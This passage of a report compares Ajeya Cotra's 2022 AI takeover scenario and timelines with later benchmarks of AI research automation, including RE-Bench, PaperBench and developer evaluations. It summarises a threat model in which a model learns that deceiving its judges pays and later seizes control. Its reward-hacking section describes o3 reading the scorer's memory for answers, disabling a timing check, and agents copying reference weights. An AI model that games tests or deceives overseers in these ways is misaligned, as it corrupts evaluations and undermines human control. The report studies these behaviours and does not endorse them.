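# How fast AI has taken over research tasks, compared with Ajeya Cotra's 2022 takeover scenario

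## The 2022 scenario and the research work it hands to AI

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI models. It involves thinking of an idea worth trying, writing the code for an experiment, running it and working out what the result means. The largest experiments run across many machines and have to be watched for failures. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. The leading companies now intend to hand it to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) collects statements of this intention, including one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. AI systems that can do this research can help build their successors, which may be better at it, so progress could speed up with each round.

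In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the essay *Without specific countermeasures*. By "transformative AI" Cotra means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in science and technology. Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of building such AI probably ends in takeover, meaning an uprising or coup by AI systems, possibly a violent one. The essay makes this case with a story about one company and one model. The story depends on AI doing research and on how quickly it comes to do so, which makes it possible to compare the story with later measurements.

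### Magma, Alex and the training recipe

The company is "Magma" and the model, a large neural network, is "Alex". Magma wants Alex to do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer: look things up, send email, use design and mathematics software, take notes, hold calls with collaborators, write code, and train other machine-learning models. It wants this work done in fields including chip design, biotechnology, robotics and machine learning itself. For simplicity, Cotra has Alex receive a picture of a computer screen and produce keystrokes. The work doesn't include bench work, though Alex can later order synthesized DNA or operate machinery remotely.

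Cotra's name for the training method is human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). It has three stages.

1. *Prediction.* Magma trains Alex to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, such as text and video. After each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the network so that it would have done a little better, and it repeats this a vast number of times.
2. *Imitation.* Alex learns to take the action a person would take in the same situation. Recordings of the screens and keystrokes of Magma's employees could supply the examples. By now Alex does roughly the sort of thing people do on computers, rather than pressing keys at random.
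3. *Reinforcement learning.* Alex works through long episodes made up of small steps. At each step it observes something, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Training pushes it towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward over the rest of the episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

The rewards come from people and from automatic scores. For a piece of software, Alex might earn reward for code that runs efficiently, for the absence of bugs that a compiler or a reviewer would catch, and for style that human judges like. For business advice, the reward might depend on how sensible the advice sounds and also on how things go when someone follows it. In a game the evaluators may simply adopt the score. Cotra compares this to an employee whose boss decides the pay but leans heavily on the sales figures, and keeps "human feedback" in the name because human judgement stays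 central. (By January 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and assesses the risks, companies were training models extensively on tasks that a program can grade.)

None of these stages was new in 2022. Developers had trained GPT-3 by prediction, used imitation as an early stage for game-playing systems, and used human feedback to make models follow instructions. Alex differed from these systems in having more varied and difficult tasks, better data and a larger network. Cotra thought a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire many people could have started such a project right away, without waiting for a new invention.

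The scenario rests on three stated assumptions. Under *racing forward*, companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity. Under *HFDT scales far*, larger models trained in the same way on more and harder tasks eventually advance frontier science on their own. Under *naive safety effort*, companies work seriously on everyday good behaviour, such as stopping a model from deleting a codebase, but take only the obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra called *HFDT scales far* plausible enough to explore, but did not defend it. She adopted the other two without believing them, to see what would happen if nobody did anything special to prevent a takeover. *HFDT scales far* matters most for timing, because if it is false, automated research has to wait for some new technique, however hard companies race. A deliberate pause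 would also delay automated research, but *racing forward* rules that out.

### Deployment, and how fast the story moves

Magma keeps Alex in a closed "lab setting" until it is capable enough and passes every safety test. Magma then connects copies of Alex to the internet and puts them to work on research, perhaps hundreds of thousands or millions at once. Cotra gives such large numbers because training a model takes far more computation than running one, so a company with enough chips to train Alex already has enough to run many copies.

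Each copy of Alex is also fast, able to read thousands of pages in a few minutes. Cotra supports this with rough arithmetic on the A100, a leading chip of 2021. About ten A100s match a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, but it would take about a thousand to store as much information as a brain does. A network of that size, spread over a thousand chips, could therefore use each of its parameters about a hundred times as often per second as a brain uses each synapse.

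The copies' research then feeds back into the copies. More efficient hardware runs more of them on the same budget, profits buy more chips, and machine-learning research makes each copy cleverer or cheaper to run. But adding copies may not increase research output proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, while doubling the inputs to research may not, because two teams may make the same discovery and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. A million copies of Alex would have to divide the work well to come close to matching a million scientists. Making each copy think faster does not raise this problem in the same way, and Cotra's story relies on both faster thinking and more copies.

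In Cotra's scenario, the speed of research leads to the takeover. People soon cannot follow what the copies are doing (Cotra compares these people to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022), so they reward crude signs of success such as profits. Alex has already learned in training that deceiving its judges sometimes brings more reward. Once the copies are strong enough, seizing control serves them better than continuing to please people, whether they want reward or something else. Slower research would give people more time to notice problems and develop safer methods, so how fast AI takes over research directly affects the danger.

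The scenario makes two assumptions about pace that are easy to check against events. The first is that science and the economy move at about their 2022 speed until Magma deploys Alex. The second is that the supply of top research talent then grows by orders of magnitude, enough to "pack decades of innovation into months". Within a few years, the world in the scenario has technologies such as digital people and self-replicating space probes.

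Cotra chose this scenario because a single model and a clear separation between the lab and the outside world make the argument easier to explain, and she warned readers that it was not what she mainly expected. She mainly expected slower progress, more specialization among models, and systems that keep learning for years while in use, with no real line between deploying one model and training the next. On that view, weaker predecessors of Alex would already have been automating parts of research, and research would already be moving quickly by the time a model as capable as Alex arrived.

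In the simplified story, almost nothing shows up in the measurements until the jump, while in the gradual one, AI's help with research rises visibly for years. A steady rise since 2022 therefore fits what Cotra expected and is no evidence for the sudden version. But she added that the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely it is to come in roughly the way the simplified story describes.

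About two weeks later, in early August 2022, Cotra lowered her bar for transformative AI in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, from automating most of what a remote scientific worker does to automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering. In her example, if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made its progress ten times faster would cut that to one year. A reader objected in a comment on the post that this treats human labour as the bottleneck, when even small experiments often have to wait for computing power. Much of the disagreement over later evidence is about this point.

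### Three quantities that measurements can track

What has an AI system actually achieved when people report that it can "do research"? The later evidence measures three quantities.

An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer on its own over many steps. In January 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would be expected to succeed half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to over twenty.

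*Task speed-up* is how much faster a person finishes a given piece of work with AI than without it. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the tasks they did with it about 1.5 to 13 times faster.

*Acceleration* is how much faster AI models are improving than in an earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

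An agent's success rate on tasks of a given length does not determine how much time it saves. If an agent succeeds half the time at a four-hour task, and a person spends half an hour instructing it and checking the result, then does the whole job by hand whenever it fails, the job takes 2.5 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.6. If instructing and checking take two hours, the average is four hours and the same agent saves no time. METR notes that some work is worth handing over only at 98% reliability or more. Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that fails less often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. Test tasks also differ from real ones, which are often badly specified and require knowledge of an existing codebase. Chan and colleagues add that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out the choice of what to investigate.

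A speed-up on particular tasks also doesn't show how much more a researcher gets done, because people change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster. Someone who used to draw one chart by hand may now have an agent draw twenty. Comparing that with the time needed to draw all twenty by hand gives a huge speed-up, but it overstates the gain because most of those charts were never worth drawing by hand. Timing only the old tasks understates the gain because it misses the benefit of shifting effort to what AI does well. METR (2026) showed in a May note that the gain in value lies between the two estimates.

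A July note by METR (2026) puts this into a formula, using an eightfold rise in the average code output of Anthropic's contributors. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, $g$ the speed-up on coding, and $\sigma$ a measure of how readily coding can stand in for other work. The uplift to the researcher as a whole is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

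and the rise in code output is $M = g^{\sigma}/U^{\sigma-1}$. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 these reduce to $U = g^{\beta}$ and $M = g$. With half of all time spent on coding beforehand, eight times as much code then means an uplift of about 2.8; with a quarter, about 1.7. Other values of $\sigma$ give other answers, and the count of code does not settle which is right.

A researcher's uplift is in turn a poor guide to acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic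 progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Cotra calls this very uncertain. She now works at METR, but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version.

Models can improve faster because a company bought more chips or hired more people, so a measured acceleration does not by itself show that AI did the extra research. METR had to judge the causes separately, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

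## The dates the scenario's author gave in 2022

In her July 2022 essay, Cotra thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI in the next 15 to 30 years, or between about 2037 and 2052. She often imagined the story of Magma and Alex taking place in the late 2020s. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years, or by mid-2032, at more than 5%.

These remarks are too imprecise to score as forecasts. "Plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, and she gave the 5% only as a lower bound, to show that the story was worth taking seriously. She chose the late 2020s partly because a world with little time to change before Alex arrives is easier to describe.

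Cotra's actual forecast, in the August update, was a probability of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about 2040, meaning she thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. These dates were all earlier than the ones she had given two years before.

| Probability that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's date in 2020 | Her date in August 2022 |
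|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

If the probability rises evenly between the dates she gave in August, it reaches almost 40% by 2037, when the July essay's 15-to-30-year window opens. The window therefore doesn't reflect her expectations well.

She changed her mind more about the near future than about the far future. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which multiplied the odds by (0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about 3. In effect, she judged what she had seen and thought about since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5.

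Cotra expected her estimates to keep changing, and suspected she was biased in both directions. She could be revising too little because a large revision would make her look unreasonable in hindsight. But she could also be leaning too far toward short timelines, since most of her friends already believed in them and her own career choices would look better if her friends were right.

### The model behind the 2020 dates

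The earlier dates came from a report on "biological anchors", which Cotra wrote mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the human brain does to guess how large a neural network would have to be to have a transformative effect. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's size, training data and performance, then give the amount of data needed to train a network of that size. Size and data together determine how much computation the training run needs. Finally, Cotra projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on its largest run. The forecast date is the year in which somebody can afford the run, so building the system would take somewhat longer.

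*Biological Anchors*, a long summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own view at the time was close to this, and in 2022 she rounded the old median to 2050.

Cotra set a very high bar for transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said it would have as much impact as the industrial revolution, and specified that it must make economic growth ten times faster. An economy that doubles about every 25 years would instead double every two and a half.

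Astral Codex Ten's later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the model's projections for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened, but its projection for algorithms was badly off. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that makes them 243 times as efficient instead of 3.7 times, so a given result would need about 65 times less computation than she had assumed. She had warned that she had done very little research on this part. The error made the 2020 dates too late, but it isn't the main reason she gave for moving them in 2022.

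### Why she moved the dates forward

The main reason was that Cotra now thought AI would need to automate less. In 2020 she had reasoned that automating science would provide many more scientists, and that technology would then advance rapidly. By 2022 she thought that automating AI development alone would have the same result almost as quickly, because the burst of AI progress that followed would produce the AI scientists.

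Cotra's example of ten years of work being done in one, which she called an oversimplification, depends on this step. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model should be enough.

Cotra also thought that AI development could be learned from shorter tasks, which would reduce the training compute needed beyond what a smaller model saved. Her 2020 report used a quantity called the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model has to work before feedback can show whether it did well. (It is a property of training, and differs from the time horizon that METR measures.) For a language model predicting the next word, it is about one second of human thought. For a model learning to master an unfamiliar video game or a new branch of mathematics from scratch, it could be hours, and training compute rises in proportion. In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative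 model would probably need to learn new skills efficiently, which raised her median for this quantity to several hours.

Over the next two years she saw little evidence that this sort of learning could be trained with much less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. She now expected the first ones to be coding models that were trained on short tasks and learned inefficiently. These could still speed up AI research enormously while doing work similar to their training tasks. Models that learn new skills the way people do would come later. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling language models up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with an effective horizon near one second. Even the short-horizon version of her 2020 model had averaged a horizon of about 32 seconds.

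Programming also had an advantage in data. AI developers could train models on public code, their companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Cotra thought that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it. Machine learning also has a fairly well-defined set of small changes to try, such as adjustments to a network's architecture or training algorithm.

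One reader of the update accepted that searching this space would bring progress, but doubted that it would be explosive. Small adjustments may be the easy gains, and going from faster AI development to automated science might take a new learning algorithm, which is much harder to search for. Cotra's argument depends on the early coding models finding improvements large enough to go beyond these easy gains.

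She had several lesser reasons. She expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research than she had previously projected. Deep learning had not "hit a wall" in the previous two years, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which equals about eight years of chip improvement at the rate she had assumed.

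Cotra took one finding, however, as a reason for slightly longer timelines. Results from Chinchilla, a language model released in 2022, showed that a network of a given size should be trained on more data than researchers had thought. One reader found her response strange, since the discovery let developers build better models for the same money. Cotra's conclusion makes sense only if the size of the network is fixed in advance by comparison with the brain, as in her 2020 method, much of which she still used for the 2022 dates.

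Cotra expected AI to take over research work step by step, not in a sudden jump. When a reader asked whether the ability to automate AI development was a good example of a "deep core of intelligence", an ability that unlocks many others once a system has it, she said she didn't see it that way. Coding models in 2022 already helped a little with some parts of a researcher's work, and she expected later models to take over more and harder parts, possibly quite fast. She was also considering a period of a few months to a year in which fairly limited systems could do a great deal of safety research before other systems could take over the world.

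### The chance of arrival in each period

The August probabilities are cumulative, so they don't directly show how likely Cotra thought arrival was in a given period. For that, one has to divide the probability added during the period by the probability still left at its start. If transformative AI has not come by 2036, the chance that it comes by 2040 is

$$\frac{50-35}{100-35} \approx 23\%.$$

The same calculation for the other periods gives an uneven picture.

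| Period | Probability added | Chance of arrival if it has not come earlier | Average chance per year on that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 points | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5 points | 6% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 points | 24% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 points | 23% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 points | 20% | 2.2% |

One reader thought 23% in four years was quite high, and another pointed to the steep fall after 2040. Cotra replied that she would probably adjust the numbers if she thought about them longer, but she defended a peak followed by a decline. She argued that spending on training was growing fast from a low base, and that each year of growth added to the chance of success. If developers were spending tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s and still had no transformative AI, they would struggle to keep increasing that spending, and the yearly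 chance would fall.

The dip between 2026 and 2030 is harder to defend. It comes from a passing remark in the update that her probability now rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and about 2050. One reader quoted the 10% with two exclamation marks. Another argued that the forecast would be far more coherent with a date of 2027.5 or 2028, because the 2026 figure looked less considered than those for 2030 and 2036. A third would have put 5% on 2026. Cotra evidently replied that the number did look a bit too high and that she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, though such intuitions changed from day to day.

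One commenter defended the early bump, suggesting that growth in computing power might reach its limit before 2026. Another worried that smoothing the numbers would lose Cotra's original intuition that transformative AI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2026. Still, given her own doubts, 15% by 2030 is a better figure to hold her to than 10% by 2026. The 10% figure also implies that if transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2026 and Cotra had learned nothing else in the meantime, her median should have moved later, to about 2045.

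### Whether computing power sets the pace

In her example of ten years shrinking to one, Cotra assumes the tenfold acceleration. The reader who objected that human labour is not the main bottleneck disputed this assumption, arguing that computing power matters most in research on the largest models, where new records usually come from.

The reader's evidence was the benchmark progress that Cotra had cited as surprisingly fast. Most of the surprise came from two tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). Minerva, which held the record on MATH, was an existing Google model with 540 billion parameters, given further training and combined with known techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning. Chinchilla, which held the record on MMLU, had the same design as an earlier model, Gopher, and used the same large amount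 of computation in training. The reader thought both results came from combining simple, mostly unoriginal methods with enormous computation, and that replacing the human researchers would not have made the computers any more powerful.

Chinchilla fits this argument less well than Minerva does. It beat Gopher with the same amount of computing power because researchers had found a better way to use it, and automated researchers might find improvements of that sort. But finding this one also took computing power, because it required many other training runs.

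The reader conceded that people are a bottleneck in making computers faster through better hardware and specialized algorithms for large-scale training. But that work is narrower than AI research as a whole, and companies keep more of it private, so a model would have less to learn from.

The objection gained some support once coding tools had improved. *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, relays reports from research engineers that AI made them more than three times faster. Steinhardt then clarified that he meant faster at writing code, and agreed that algorithmic progress was not three times faster. Someone he checked with confirmed the threefold figure but said the new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run. Steinhardt added that more automation might not remove this bottleneck until AI could choose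 better experiments than people do. These are secondhand reports from a few engineers, but they match the reader's prediction.

Cotra's 2026 estimate also gives computing power for experiments as much weight as research labour. With that weighting, algorithms improve ten times as fast only when research labour grows a hundredfold. The 2022 example could still come true, but it would take far more than ten times as many researchers.

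### Three yardsticks

The median forecast of about 2040 is the best statement of what Cotra expected. It refers to the lower bar, which requires AI to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, and thereby speed up AI progress manyfold. If AI did most of the tasks but progress only doubled, the bar would not be met. The 2020 report left out outside events that might halt AI research, and a reader of the update warned that strict regulation could delay everything by decades. In late 2026, the 2040 date can be tested only indirectly, by how close AI has come to the bar and how far Cotra has since moved her forecasts.

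The story is set in the late 2020s, so a developer would have to build something like Alex by about 2029 for events to match it. The August forecast gave that less than a 15% chance. Such a system could therefore arrive a decade before Cotra's median date and still not be early by the story's timeline.

The remaining measure is the effect of deployment, which concerns the size of the change more than its date. Matching the scenario would require decades of innovation within months. An AI system could equal Alex on every test of research skill and still fall far short of this if a shortage of chips delayed its experiments.

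## RE-Bench: AI agents and human experts on the same research-engineering tasks

Cotra expected coding models to be the first to speed up AI research, and tests of research engineering come closest to measuring their work. Research engineering is the practical side of machine-learning research: writing code and making it faster, training models, and running experiments to see what helps. METR's *RE-Bench*, released in November 2024, gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks. Each task, which METR calls an environment, consists of a computer with starting code or a starting model, written instructions, and a scoring program.

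| What the person or agent has to do | Starting result | Reference result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a script that trains a language model a little further | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Speed up a program that computes running totals on a GPU (the kind of chip used for most AI work) | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Repair a language model whose word representations have been shuffled | error of 10.5 | error of 2.8 |
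| Build a language model without using division or exponentiation | error of 7.64 | error of 4.6 |
| Predict the best settings for a training run from runs at most a fiftieth of its size | score of 0.24 | score of 0.84 |
| Train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions | wins 54% of comparisons | wins 85% |
| Get the older model GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 0% solved | 13% solved |

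METR wanted early improvements to be easy to find and the best scores to be very hard to reach. It also deliberately made some tasks artificial, such as building a language model without division. METR's Neev Parikh conceded in a December 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, that nobody needs such a model. But there are no published instructions for building one, so an agent can't rely on memorized code.

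### One task from instructions to score

The script in the first environment trains an existing language model on 1,000 more examples. It also copies the model and converts its format. The task is to make the script faster without changing what it produces.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a software engineer's later replication, rewords the rules. The person or agent may change anything in the folder but may not download new software, and the script must still train the model. A checking program compares the new model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with those of a reference model. If the differences add up to 5.3 or more, the attempt doesn't count.

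One honest improvement is to turn off activation checkpointing, a setting that saves memory by computing some things twice. Suppose that this and a few other changes bring the time down to 160 seconds. METR takes the logarithm of the time and rescales it so that the starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln 272 - \ln 160}{\ln 272 - \ln 94} \approx 0.5$$

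Each further half point requires cutting the time by about 41%, first to 94 seconds and then to about 55. The reference solution comes from the task's designer, who typically spent several days on it, so a score of 1 is hard to reach in eight hours, though some people have scored higher.

### Why the experts overtook the agents

To get human scores, METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). It recruited them from its staff's professional contacts, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students, and matched them to tasks in their specialities. The experts could use the internet and AI assistants, so their scores include some help from AI.

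*Technical Performance*, part of a survey of AI progress by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that with two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were ahead with an average score of 0.64, and the leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

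Parikh's explanation was that people spend the first hour or two reading the code and looking up known methods, and make little progress in that time. An agent writes a solution within minutes and may have made some progress after a quarter of an hour. But the agents of 2024 often got stuck repeating a failed approach. They did much better when METR restarted them from scratch. The best of sixteen half-hour runs beat a single eight-hour run. People gained more from continuing, because what they had learned about the code helped them with each new idea.

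The agents' lead at two hours was less impressive than it looks as a ratio, because the experts had barely begun to score. METR had also asked the experts to do well at two hours and as well as possible at eight, which may have lowered their scores at both times.

The 32-hour comparison is even weaker evidence about long projects, because nobody worked for 32 hours. METR took the best score from four experts' eight-hour attempts, repeated this for many random groups of four, and averaged the results. It did the same for agents, with more and shorter runs. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean. The human gains after eight hours therefore come from picking the best of several experts, and only the first eight hours provide evidence that people build on what they learn.

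### Replicating published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, fills part of this gap because some of its human participants did keep working. It gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce the results by writing all the code from scratch, without looking at the original code.

The team worked with the papers' authors to break the work down into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Some cover whether the code looks right, and others cover whether it ran and whether the results match the paper. The score is a weighted average. An AI judge grades the attempts, less accurately than an expert would. The agent doesn't see the requirements and has to work out from the paper what matters.

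The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Most models often stopped early, saying they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option to stop and told agents to work piece by piece, o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude fell to 16.1%. With the same set-up, o1 reached 43.4% on a version of the test that grades only the code. Writing plausible code was evidently much easier for it than getting the experiments to work.

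For the human comparison, three people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted each of four papers. After a week, only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of human work, they scored 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model led at first but gained almost nothing after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. The RE-Bench pattern therefore also appeared when one person kept working on the same project and when the agent had no score to improve.

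### Scores since 2024

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset taken from METR's published run logs, shows how later models did on the seven tasks. METR reuses the tasks to measure time horizons, so the logs record whether each run succeeded or failed.

| Model | Released | Share of RE-Bench runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 9% |
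| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

A pass is much harder to get than a good score on the original scale. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading agents in 2024, passed fewer than one in ten runs. So the pass rates can't show exactly when agents overtook experts at eight hours.

Progress was also less even than the table suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same month as Opus 4.6 and passed only 25%. There are seven tasks, so a model that always fails one loses 14 percentage points. But a rise from 9% to 97% in sixteen months is far too large to be explained by luck on one or two tasks.

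### Agents that exploit the scoring

Some high scores come from cheating. In the environment with the training script, an agent can skip the training and copy the reference model's weights, which match perfectly. Parikh saw an agent do this in 2024. If the copying took five seconds, the run would score about 3.8. Adding one such run to nine runs without cheating that each scored 0.5 would raise the average to 0.83.

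Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 eventually did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. Asked to write a fast GPU program, o3 wrote one that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broader set of METR's software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, perhaps because agents could read the whole scoring program or because the tasks were harder. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human experts, even though it paid them more for better scores.

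The engineer who replicated the finding on the training script got the same result in all 10 runs, as judged by another AI model. Rewording the instructions to rule out copying didn't help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to 3 out of 10.

METR looks for such runs and excludes them from its reported results, but when it compared two ways of finding them, each missed at least one case that the other caught. Later pass rates may therefore be somewhat too high. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model tested exploited flawed instructions or scoring, and that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason made this substantially more common. Claude models did it least, which makes cheating a less likely explanation for Opus 4.6's 97% but doesn't rule it out.

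Test designers have responded by hiding more of the scoring. Bespoke Labs built AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks that give agents 24 hours each. Agents see one set of scores while they work, but a hidden test measures how well their solutions hold up. The ranking of models changes with how long they have been working, so a single time limit can mislead here too. By late 2026 companies were also correcting for cheating in their published results. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 gives "cheating adjusted accuracy" for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

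### The developers' own tests

AI companies run similar tests before releasing a model, partly to find out whether it could do AI research with little human help. Anthropic's tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included speeding up GPU programs, training a language model, forecasting time series, teaching a four-legged robot to move and writing a compiler. Anthropic sets thresholds on such tests, and a model that stays below them is clearly not yet dangerous in this respect. The thresholds stop being useful once the tests are saturated, which means models do so well that the results no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

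When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described its AI research tests as close to saturated. Three months later, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had saturated them. On the test of GPU programs, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. The summary page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists 190-fold for it with the standard set-up, and 399-fold for its more powerful successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The software around the model could therefore more than double its result, and a company that tested only the standard set-up would have put Opus 4.6 well below the 40-hour mark.

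Because the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, Anthropic's decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

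Google's tests seem to have left models more room to improve. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* relays that Google reported gains in machine-learning research for Gemini 3.1 Pro but considered the model too inconsistent.

### What the tests leave out, and what they say about 2022

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen the question. RE-Bench gives the agent a goal and a way to measure it. PaperBench gives the agent a finished paper, which shows that the idea works and which experiments demonstrate it. Researchers usually know neither in advance, and METR has built separate tests of the judgement this requires. The projects are also self-contained, with no large existing codebase to learn.

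The experiments also use little compute, with no RE-Bench task using more than eight GPUs and one using none. The task of predicting the best settings for a larger training run is closest to what leading companies do, but METR later dropped it from its RE-Bench evaluations because agents often did well through lucky guesses.

Agents could succeed by starting over many times because the experiments were cheap and scored automatically. Parikh pointed out that someone has to pay for all the runs to find out which is best. A company can afford sixteen attempts at speeding up a script, but it can't train its largest model sixteen times and keep the best one, so it needs researchers who can choose a good approach beforehand. This is the shortage of computing power that Cotra's critic pointed to in 2022.

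Writing code and training other models were only part of Alex's job. Agents were faster than experts at short, well-specified pieces of both in November 2024. By February 2026 the best model passed nearly every run on tasks that take an expert a working day. Agents were also doing significant engineering work at AI companies by then, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). These results came before the late 2020s, when the story is set, and long before Cotra's median of 2040. Coding also came first, as she had expected.

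Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the runs, but it was not an automated researcher. METR criticized the survey but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's reasons were that its own evaluations suggested the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and that nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. A model could pass all seven RE-Bench tasks and still be far from Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI.

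## Time horizons: how long a task AI agents can complete, and how fast that grows

Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every RE-Bench run, so the benchmark's seven tasks leave little room to measure its successors. They are also far too hard to distinguish between models from 2020. METR's time horizon covers a much wider range of ability because it puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used it to compare models going back to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. They credit the idea to Richard Ngo and note that Cotra had discussed something similar.

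### How METR computes a time horizon

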